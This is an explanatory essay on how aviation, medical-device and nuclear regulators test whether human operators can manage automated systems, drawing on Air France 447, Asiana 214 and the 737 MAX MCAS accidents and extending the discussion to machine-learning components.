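### Hard limits and soft limits

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. One of its limits is the stall. A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing, the wing loses lift and the aircraft sinks. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose, which can feel wrong when the aircraft is already falling.

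Airbus uses hard limits, which stop a pilot from commanding the aircraft outside its flight envelope, while Boeing uses soft limits, which the pilot can override after a warning. Kahn and colleagues treat the two as opposite design philosophies.

Hard limits are most useful in an emergency that leaves no time for careful flying. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. With soft limits, a frightened pilot has to find that point by feel and by listening for warnings.

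The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency and that limits depend on sensors that can fail. A pilot might rightly overstress the aircraft to avoid a hillside, or disregard a limit the computer calculated from a faulty reading.

Each approach is prone to a different kind of accident. Under soft limits, a startled pilot can fly a working aircraft outside its flight envelope. Under hard limits, pilots may come to believe that the aircraft cannot stall, and be unprepared in the rare case that a fault removes the protection. A hard limit could also block a correct command if it receives false data.

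Kahn and colleagues consider both philosophies effective when a company applies them consistently in design, training and operations. The difference is also smaller than the companies' reputations suggest. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) summary they reproduce, Airbus's automation must not work against the pilot inside the normal flight envelope unless safety absolutely requires it. Boeing emphasizes the pilot's authority, yet it fitted the 737 MAX with software that pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. In the aircraft's two fatal accidents, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, according to the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The pilots could override the software, but that authority is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the automation is doing.

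### Air France 447: the warning that stopped

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. It had been flying at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. The French accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from recorders recovered 23 months later in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

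| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the pilots saw and heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Ice crystals block the speed probes. The pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up. | The speed on the left-hand display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot announces that they have lost the speeds and the aircraft's protections. | Fault messages replace one another on the central screen. |
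| 31 seconds | The aircraft is near 37,000 feet, still climbing and losing speed. | The left-hand speed is correct again, at 223 knots. |
| 46 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling up. | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute. | The stall warning stops. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea. | Ground-proximity warnings have sounded for the last 11 seconds. |

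The original fault lasted about a minute at most, while blocked probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, gave false speeds. The flight computers compare three speeds, and when these disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", which prevents a stall, to a form of "alternate law", which does not.

Under the new control law, the aircraft responded more directly when the pilot rolled it left or right, and the pilot flying made large corrections that kept it rocking. In pitch it handled almost as before. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who lets the speed fall has to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up, and so feels the stall coming. The A330 in alternate law gives no such cue. BEA thought this might have helped hide the approaching stall.

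The computers had detected that the speed readings conflicted, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

The stall warning first sounded twice, so briefly that the pilots could easily have taken it for a false alarm. BEA found that almost every crew who had heard the warning in similar incidents had thought it irrelevant. When it started again, an altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. The marker that normally shows the stall speed had disappeared because the computers had classed the speed readings as unreliable. Four seconds before the warning restarted, the flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to steer, had come back by itself in a new mode. It was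 now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, but the correct response was to lower the nose.

The warning stopped because the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots. This rule prevents false warnings when there is too little airflow to measure. The designers had not allowed for an aircraft falling so steeply that its probes registered almost no forward speed, so the warning stopped as the stall got worse. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and it stopped again. AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) reports that the warning sounded more than 70 times.

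Nobody knows what the pilot flying believed. He may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had the impression of speed, cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have thought that normal law still protected him from a stall. These two errors call for different changes to the display. Showing the angle of attack, which the A330 did not give its pilots, would help someone who has misjudged the aircraft's speed. A clearer sign that stall protection has gone would help with mode confusion.

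Better feedback would have been most likely to help in the first 46 seconds, before the continuous warning began. A plain message that the speeds disagreed could have directed the crew to the right procedure, which includes switching off the flight directors. BEA recommended that EASA study such a message. It also recommended reviewing the flight director's automatic return and the 60-knot cut-off, and asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

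But these changes might not have saved the flight. The crew noticed within 11 seconds that they had lost the speed readings, but did not start the procedure. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or manual flying at high altitude. A warning that kept sounding would have helped the captain understand the situation when he returned. But by then the angle of attack was above 40 degrees, and BEA doubted that anyone could have recovered the aircraft without an exceptionally clear grasp of what was happening.

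### Asiana 214: the mode on the display

In the Air France accident, the computers had in effect already diagnosed the problem, but the interface did not display the diagnosis. On Asiana 214, three pilots missed the vital word even though it was on the display.

On the clear morning of 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco too high for a normal landing. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the pilot flying tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The panel was set to 3,000 feet, which was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control the speed.

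All three pilots in the cockpit later said they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the selected speed of 137 knots. They had some reason to, because the 777's autothrottle normally switches itself on if the aircraft gets too slow. This "wake-up" feature does not work when the autothrottle is in HOLD. The NTSB investigator Roger Cox reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died.

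This is a purer case of mode confusion than Air France 447, because nothing had failed. The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, but it showed only the state of the autothrottle. The pilots had to remember that in this state nothing was controlling the speed. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and simulator training demonstrated the wake-up feature without showing when it would not work. Investigators interviewed other 777 pilots, and many of them had not understood the exception either. According to KQED, US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

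The pilots could even have restored speed control by accident. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that having both flight directors off at once would have reset the autothrottle. Asiana's pilots customarily did this on visual approaches, but on this one they always had at least one on. It is hard for anyone to keep a system in mind when such an indirect action restores a vital function.

A display that clearly showed that the speed was uncontrolled might have helped, and so might an earlier alert. According to AIN, the existing low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before impact. But an alert set to go off at a higher speed would also sound on normal approaches, and pilots would learn to ignore it. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for an alert that takes account of the context. Such an alert could, for example, go off when low speed coincides with low height and idling engines.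 The NTSB also asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls speed and to use the results to make such interfaces more intuitive.

Here, too, feedback has limits as a remedy. The pilots could see the runway, the falling speed and the lights beside the runway that showed they were too low. Cox counted 28 seconds between the speed dropping below 137 knots and someone pushing the levers forward. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet but did not begin to climb until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The NTSB listed the crew's handling of the descent and speed first among the causes, and the complexity of the automation, with its poor documentation and training, as a contributing factor. Boeing disputed the findings, according to AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings*.

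The two aircraft's manufacturers held opposite views on authority, but in both aircraft a low-speed protection was absent when the crew needed it. Whether the pilots knew which protections they had at that moment mattered more than whether the limits were hard or soft.

### What the rules require

The main rule on cockpit interfaces is section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), which applies to large airliners. The FAA adopted it in May 2013, two months before the Asiana crash, and Europe already had its own version. The FAA was responding to a longer record in which crew error figured in most airliner accidents, rather than to either of these two accidents. Manufacturers had little guidance on how design contributed to crew error. The A330 and the 777 entered service in the 1990s, so they did not have to meet the rule when they were first approved.

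eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* gives the full text, and EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* carries the nearly identical European specification, CS 25.1302. The rule has four main requirements. The table applies them in hindsight to the two accidents.

| Requirement | Air France 447 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots must have the controls and information their tasks need | No message that the speeds disagreed | The mode was on display |
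| Information must be clear, usable in the time available, and show the effects of the crew's actions | Lowering the nose, the correct action, set off the warning | Pulling the levers back ended speed control, and one green word marked the change |
| Behaviour that matters to the crew must be predictable and unambiguous, and must let them step in | The flight director returned by itself in a new mode | The wake-up feature did not work in HOLD |
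| Where practicable, equipment must help the crew manage errors that are reasonably likely in service | The stall warning cut out during the stall | The low-speed alert came too late |

The last requirement does not cover malicious or reckless acts, acts under threat of violence, or errors of skill in flying by hand. The abrupt pull on the stick in the first seconds of the Air France emergency would probably count as an error of skill, but misreading the stall warning would not.

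A related rule requires the controls, indications and alerts of autopilots and similar equipment to minimise confusion about how the equipment behaves (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2013). Of the airworthiness rules, this one comes closest to directly banning designs that cause mode confusion.

To meet all these requirements, an aircraft maker only has to show that its equipment works for a qualified crew trained to use it, and the rule does not cover the training itself. On the 777, anyone who knew about the exception could predict how HOLD would behave, but the courses did not reliably teach the exception. A regulator could therefore judge the interface adequate by assuming training that pilots never get.

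### Ranking the alerts

Section 25.1322 governs alerts. It ranks them by how quickly the crew must respond:

- A warning, in red, requires the crew's immediate attention and an immediate response.
- A caution, in amber or yellow, requires immediate attention and a later response.
- An advisory requires the crew to know about a condition, and may call for a later response.

Warnings and cautions must reach the pilot through at least two senses, for example a sound and a light. Alerts must be understandable even when several occur at once, and the design must minimize false and unnecessary ones.

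The A330's stall warning would meet these requirements poorly in the conditions of the Air France flight. Other faults could set off the red light that came with it, so only the sound identified a stall. The altitude alert competed with the warning, and earlier short warnings had given pilots reason to doubt it. Section 25.1322 also requires an alert to end when the condition ends, so that old alerts do not clutter the cockpit. The Air France warning stopped while the condition was getting worse. The 60-knot cut-off was meant to prevent false alarms, a goal the rule endorses, but it shows that a designer can go too far in preventing them.

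Ranking alerts helps a pilot decide which to deal with first, but a pilot who sees five correctly ranked alerts may still not know what single fault caused them all.

### How a manufacturer proves it

A rule that behaviour must be "predictable" is hard to test. The FAA turned the rule into a procedure in its advisory circular *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The circular is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method.

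The manufacturer begins by listing every system and feature that the crew interacts with. It then does a task analysis, writing down each one's intended function and the tasks this gives the crew, and comparing the two. For an autothrottle, the function might be to hold a selected speed. The crew's tasks would include choosing the speed, checking that the system holds it, noticing when it stops, and taking over.

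Next, the manufacturer rates each feature for novelty, complexity and integration with other systems. A feature can be novel because it uses new technology or because it changes the crew's procedures, responsibilities or way of interacting with the aircraft. Complexity is judged from the crew's perspective, so one knob with several modes may count as complex even if its wiring is simple. The ratings determine how closely the FAA will examine the feature. A new but simple feature will usually get less scrutiny than one that is new and complex.

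The manufacturer then works out which requirements apply to each feature and agrees with the FAA on how to prove that the feature meets them. This produces a large table matching features and requirements with types of evidence. For a familiar feature, it may be enough to show that it resembles one already approved. A new one may need analysis, trials with pilots in a mock-up or simulator, and flight tests. The FAA encourages manufacturers to involve it early, because a problem found late can mean redesigning the cockpit.

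The value of a simulator trial depends on its scenarios. Suppose a manufacturer tests a 777-style autothrottle by having crews let the speed fall in an ordinary mode. The wake-up feature works every time, and the crews describe it as predictable. A more useful trial would start with an approach that is too high, give crews a reason to pull the levers to idle, and record how many crews notice that nothing is controlling the speed. The manufacturer can design that trial only if its task analysis has already identified that the wake-up feature does not work in this situation.

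The procedure works best when engineers can list a system's modes and the conditions for moving between them. With the 777, engineers could find the exception in the design documents.

### When nobody can list the behaviour

A machine-learning component does not come with such a list. For example, a hypothetical neural network might recognise runways in camera images and give the pilot steering cues. Its developers could measure how often it is right on a large set of test images, but they could not write down what it will do with every combination of glare, rain, worn paint and nearby roads that look like runways.

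Section 25.1302 does not necessarily rule out such a component. It requires predictability only in behaviour that matters to the crew's work, and pilots do not need to predict a network's internal calculations. A manufacturer could enclose the network in a system with a few simple states. For instance, the system could show the cues only in the lighting and weather for which the company has tested the network, and only while they agree with the aircraft's position from another source. Otherwise it would remove the cues and alert the pilot. The crew would then need to learn two states, "available" and "unavailable".

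The weak point is a confident error under approved conditions. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway and the second source is too imprecise to show the difference, the interface will indicate no problem. The manufacturer has to show that this happens rarely enough and that pilots have a realistic chance of noticing it. Test images cannot establish the second point, because it depends on the pilots.

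EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers part of this under the name "operational explainability". It separates the explanations engineers and accident investigators need from those that help someone using the system. Explanations for the user must be relevant to the decision, suitably detailed and available at the right time. The manufacturer has to decide which outputs need explaining, and design the system to indicate how reliable an output is and to warn the user when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

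Timing is probably the hardest of these. The Air France crew had 46 seconds and too many messages, so a paragraph explaining how a computer had reached its conclusion would have made matters worse. In the runway example, a pilot at 500 feet can use the message "Camera guidance lost: glare", while a picture showing which pixels influenced the network is more useful to an engineer the next day. The experiments with physicians showed that a persuasive explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong answer, so a manufacturer would need to test its explanations when the system is wrong as well as when it is right.

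The concept paper adds requirements for what it calls human-AI teaming, which is Level 2 on EASA's scale. It calls Level 2A cooperation and Level 2B collaboration, because at Level 2B the person and the system share a goal and can change who does what. A Level 2B system therefore has to support a shared understanding of the situation. It should be able to ask the pilot to cross-check a decision, propose a better plan and give reasons, and adjust the division of tasks when circumstances change.

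A flexible division of tasks might relieve a pilot in a crisis, but it also gives the pilot more to keep track of. If a virtual co-pilot can take over the radio, the navigation or the speed as the workload rises, the pilot needs to know at every moment which of these it has taken. The Asiana crew lost track of a single function after one handover. To meet both the teaming requirements and CS 25.1302, a manufacturer will have to make every handover obvious and probably limit their number.

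EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published proposed specifications for Levels 1 and 2 in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to fit the specifications into the rules for individual fields, such as aircraft certification and air traffic control. It published the draft guidance on Level 3 in June 2026. The concept papers are not law, and a proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it. In the meantime, CS 25.1302 applies to an airliner's cockpit equipment whether or not it contains machine learning.

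## When a safety case counts on a human response, and how to test it

Engineers often rely on a person to keep a fault from becoming an accident. They record this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The assumed response is the human action, and the time allowed for it, that engineers count on when they rate a failure in a safety assessment. On the Asiana aircraft, for example, the assumed response might have been that a pilot who loses automatic speed control will notice and push the thrust levers forward while the aircraft can still climb away.

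An assumed response requires the operator to notice the fault, identify it, choose an action and complete it, so it covers more than reaction time. It also differs from a procedure, which tells operators what to do once they know what is wrong. The Air France crew had a procedure for unreliable speed readings but never started it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a "use error" as an action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected, has a result the user did not expect, and could cause harm. It does not count if a device failure was the only cause. Since the manufacturer's expectation is the standard, a use error can mean that the user slipped or that the manufacturer expected something unrealistic.

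### How the response changes a failure's rating

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to show that an airliner's systems are safe enough. Engineers list what could go wrong with each function and rate how bad the effects would be. They then show that the worst effects are the least likely.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
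|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work that nobody can rely on the crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

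The limits are orders of magnitude, averaged over flights. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

The pilot response that engineers assume can affect which class they give a fault. Suppose a fault would crash the aircraft if nobody did anything, but a pilot can easily correct it. Engineers may rate the fault by the effects that remain after the correction, perhaps a busy few minutes, and call it major. The rules then allow the fault to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures no longer applies. The design can therefore omit a second sensor because engineers assume the pilot will correct the fault.

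Under the FAA's conditions for relying on crew action, the manufacturer should verify that the aircraft gives the indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. It should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and confirm their judgement in a simulator or in flight if the situation is complex. It should also consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all, and not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

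But the FAA does not ask how often crews will fail, because it does not think putting a probability on crew error is currently feasible. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts can assume that the crew's action will succeed, which sets the probability of crew failure to zero in the calculation.

### One crew in a hundred

A small chance of failure can matter a great deal. Let *λ* be the rate at which a fault occurs and *h* the share of crews who do not recover from it. If every failure to recover ends in a crash, the rate of crashes is

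*λ* · *h*

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours is tolerable if it is classed as a major condition. If one crew in 100 does not recover from it, the crash rate is 1/100,000 × 1/100, or one crash per 10 million flight hours. That is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have such a crash about every three years. At the limit for catastrophic failures, it would have one about every 330 years. With the same fault rate, the fleet would stay within that limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover.

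These numbers are made up, and a single value of *h* is a simplification, because the same crew might recover easily at high altitude in daylight and fail just after a night take-off. But the example shows that engineers make a strong assumption when they lower a rating from catastrophic to major because they expect pilots to respond.

### MCAS and the response Boeing expected

Boeing counted on pilots to respond in a certain way when it assessed the safety of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined that assumption after the aircraft's two fatal accidents.

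The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which in some conditions tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and a high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

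Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It reasoned that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the controls getting heavier, and could keep the aircraft level with the control column or the trim switches. If the nose-down movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure, and follow the procedure for it, which includes setting two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim and then trimming by hand. Boeing used the same general assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

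Boeing also had pilots assess the failure in a simulator, which moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the faulty sensor reading that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore had one problem with clear symptoms. On a real flight, the same bad reading would also make the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When Boeing revised MCAS in 2016 to improve the aircraft's handling at lower speeds, pilots assessed it in the simulator again, and Boeing kept the rating.

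Three crews then faced the real failure.

| Flight | How the crew responded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | They countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, and cut it off again. | They landed safely after trimming by hand |
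| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | They countered most of more than 20 nose-down movements in about six minutes, but only partly countered the last few. | All 189 people aboard died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | The captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second. The crew then apparently used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim. | All 157 people aboard died |

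None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Boeing had considered continuous nose-down movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had corrected it. A crew busy with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings could reasonably see each movement as a separate nuisance.

The Ethiopian flight is also evidence against relying on instructions alone. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the effects of a false sensor reading and telling pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorded data suggest that they had turned the electric trim back on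 by about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A safety case that counts on the crew's response therefore has to allow for the state the aircraft will be in by the time they act.

Three flights are too few to estimate *h*. But if only one crew in 10,000 failed to recover, the chance of two or more failures among three crews would be about 3 in 100 million. The NTSB acknowledged that crew skill, training and experience may have made a difference, but the assessment was supposed to cover the pilots who would fly the aircraft.

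### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to review every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for all the alerts that could accompany the failure. Where pilots might respond differently, the NTSB wanted Boeing to change the design, procedures or training. It wanted the same for other airliners, and wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

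It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then to write them into its rules and guidance. As early as 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The last two recommendations were for standards for systems that indicate which problem pilots should deal with first, and for a requirement to install such systems. BEA had recommended studying something similar after Air France 447.

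According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that both Boeing and the FAA had expected the crews to respond differently.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with revised software. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it with the column. These changes make the fault less likely and easier to survive if the pilots respond slowly.

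Congress addressed assumed pilot response times in a law passed in December 2020. The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* would prohibit the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the applicant has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The applicant would have to support those assumptions with test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus on response times. The prohibition begins only after the FAA has issued certain regulations. The FAA's 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to document pilot response times, but it is not binding.

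A second provision requires new airliner designs to have an alerting system that ranks alerts and helps the crew decide what to do first. Designs are exempt if the manufacturer applied for certification before 27 December 2020. Congress later set separate conditions for the MAX family, and the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists two safety enhancements. One is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which checks the sensors by calculating the angle from other data. The other is a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, like the one that shook the captain's column throughout the earlier Lion Air flight.

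The FAA approved two more 737 MAX models in 2026. In August it certified the MAX-7, which has updated flight-control software and crew alerts (FAA, 2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported the approval of the larger MAX-10 in October. That approval triggered two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, every new MAX must have both enhancements or their equivalents to receive its first airworthiness certificate. From October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX without them.

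There has been less progress on who takes part in the tests. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA must now include airline pilots of varying experience, from US and foreign carriers, when it evaluates the training for a new airliner. Tests of the cockpit design are separate. After the crashes, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) listed pilot response time and representative pilots among the subjects needing work. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* says that industry guidance still lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. Test pilots practise unusual failures as part of their job, so a design that only they can handle may pass the tests.

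### Testing medical devices with their users

The FDA has a more developed procedure for testing whether ordinary users can do what a manufacturer expects. Like the FAA, it accepts that nobody can reliably estimate how likely a use error is, but it concludes instead that the manufacturer should decide what needs attention based on how severe the harm could be, and then watch people use the device.

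Human factors validation tests whether representative users can safely do critical tasks with the finished interface. A critical task is one that could seriously harm the patient or user if someone does it wrong or skips it. On an infusion pump, setting the dose is a critical task, and so is disconnecting the line from the patient before flushing it.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If both nurses and patients will use the pump, the manufacturer needs at least 30 people. Participants should differ in ways that affect how they use the device. For a diabetes device, they might include people with poor eyesight or numb fingers, since diabetes can cause both. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where only employees will use the device.

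Test conditions should be realistic, with dim lighting, distractions or several alarms if users will face them. Participants get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even days before the test, because people forget. They work without help, and researchers are not allowed to ask them to think aloud, since that changes how people behave. For rare but dangerous situations, the manufacturer has to create a scenario that includes the critical task.

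The manufacturer must then investigate every use error on a critical task, as well as close calls in which the user recovered in time. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, those three and two others who made no error say the options on the screen confused them. The manufacturer redesigns and retests the screen. If the manufacturer had counted only errors, it would have missed two of the five people who found the screen confusing.

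The test has no passing score. Three errors by 15 people may be acceptable if the harm is small or no practical change would help, while one error may require a redesign. A manufacturer that responds to a bad result with new instructions or more training has to show that they work. In the MAX case, a similar rule would have required evidence that the revised flight manual changed what crews did.

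The FDA revised this guidance in August 2026. According to the consultancy Research Collective, the revision updates definitions and removes a recommended report outline, but keeps the central framework. A companion guidance from May 2026 covers when a manufacturer must send its results to the FDA. *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a manufacturer no longer automatically has to submit validation data because a device has a critical task. The manufacturer also considers how complex the interface is, how long people have used it safely and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to ask for the results in many cases anyway.

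### Control rooms after Three Mile Island

A nuclear plant's operators work as a crew, and they may have to diagnose a fault while the plant's condition keeps changing. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled the valve to close, so the operators believed the valve had closed. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because a misleading level reading led them to think there was too much water. About half the core melted.

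Afterwards, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to review their control rooms for human factors problems and to add a display of the most important safety readings. For new control rooms and major changes, its review guide, NUREG-0711, describes a final test called integrated system validation. Crews work in a full-scope simulator, a replica of the control room connected to a computer model of the plant. If they close a valve or start a pump, the model calculates how the plant would respond.

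The participants should be people like those who will run the plant, rather than its designers or training staff. Scenarios include normal operation, failed instruments, accidents and the human actions that the plant's safety analysis most depends on. Observers record whether the plant stays within its limits, whether the crew completes its tasks in time, what the operators understand and how hard they have to work.

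A simulated fault can therefore trigger all the alarms and false readings that a real one would. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not reproduce the full set. A nuclear-style test would have started with the false sensor reading, which would then have made the control column shake and the displays conflict.

The NRC also compares the time available for a manual action with the time crews need. If operators have 30 minutes to start a pump and the slowest crew takes 20, the margin is 10 minutes. A test in which every crew succeeds with seconds to spare is much weaker evidence, because a crew in a real emergency might be tired or interrupted.

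Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of human error, which the FAA considers infeasible. In human reliability analysis, they break an action into steps, estimate how often people get each step wrong, and adjust for stress, time pressure and the quality of the interface. Different analysts can produce very different estimates for the same action, so the FAA has reason to be cautious. But leaving the error probability, *h*, out of the calculation treats it as zero, which is certainly wrong. Even a rough range for *h* would show which safety ratings depend on nearly every crew responding correctly.

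### What fifteen users can reveal

If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will encounter it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The part in brackets is the chance that one participant has no trouble. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that none of the *n* participants has trouble, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that the test reveals the problem.

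| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 users reveal the problem | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | about 30,000 |

A test with 15 users will usually find common problems but miss rare ones. In the aviation example, where one crew in 100 did not recover, a trial with 15 crews would miss the problem 86% of the time. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 crews to have a good chance of detecting a failure rate of one in 10,000, the highest rate the example allows.

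Even if all 15 crews recover, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Fifteen successes therefore don't show that a catastrophic fault can safely be rated as major.

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 partly on a study by Laura Faulkner, who tested one piece of software with 60 people. Random groups of 15 found on average 97% of the problems that the 60 people found between them, and never less than 90%. Groups of five found 86% on average but sometimes only 55%. These percentages leave out any problems that all 60 people missed, and a problem affecting 1% of users would have had only a 45% chance of appearing in the study.

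The FDA itself warns that such formulas don't account for differences in users' skill or for the way one problem can make another more or less likely. The agency treats validation as a way to find design flaws and understand their causes, not to measure how often people fail. For that purpose, a test with 15 people can teach a manufacturer a lot, since one confused nurse may be enough to expose a badly labelled button.

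For rare failures, it is better to depend less on the human response. The FDA prefers manufacturers to remove a hazard through design first, then add protective measures such as interlocks and alarms, and only then rely on instructions and training. If a connector fits only the right tube, the manufacturer does not need to test 30,000 users to show that people rarely choose the wrong one. The revised MCAS applies the same idea by comparing two sensors, so pilots no longer have to save the aircraft after one bad reading.

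### When the system changes after the test

The FDA asks manufacturers to test the final design. This is straightforward for a pump with fixed menus, but harder for an AI system, which can behave differently from case to case and from one version to the next.

An AI's advice varies from case to case, so a test can look reassuring just because no dangerous advice came up. If an AI gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases and 15 clinicians each handle one case, there is an 86% chance that none of them will see any. The test would then show only that clinicians do well with good advice. Researchers have to plant errors, as they did in the heart-sound study, to find out whether clinicians catch them.

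A software update can make a test result out of date even if the screen looks the same. Suppose an update makes the hypothetical chest X-ray program better at finding most tumours but worse at finding those behind the heart. Radiologists learned where to look twice from the old version, so they may check the wrong places. They may also check less overall because the program is right more often. The program could pass every accuracy test even though the safety case's assumption that radiologists will catch what it misses has become less realistic.

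The FDA's rules for modified devices cover this only in part. A manufacturer should reassess the risks of a change and repeat the validation for the tasks it affects. According to Lenz, what it submits depends on whether it has changed the device's interface, users, uses, environment, user training or labelling. If it has changed none of these, a short summary is generally enough. The FDA counts a device's "logic of operation" as part of the interface, which gives it grounds to look further when a model is retrained, even though retraining might seem to change nothing on this list. But that wording does not clearly cover a shift in the kinds of errors a model makes.

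In December 2024, the FDA also finalised guidance specifically for AI on "predetermined change control plans". A manufacturer can use such a plan to get approval in advance for a set of future changes, then make them without a new submission each time. The plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer should also explain how it will tell users about updates and monitor the device in use.

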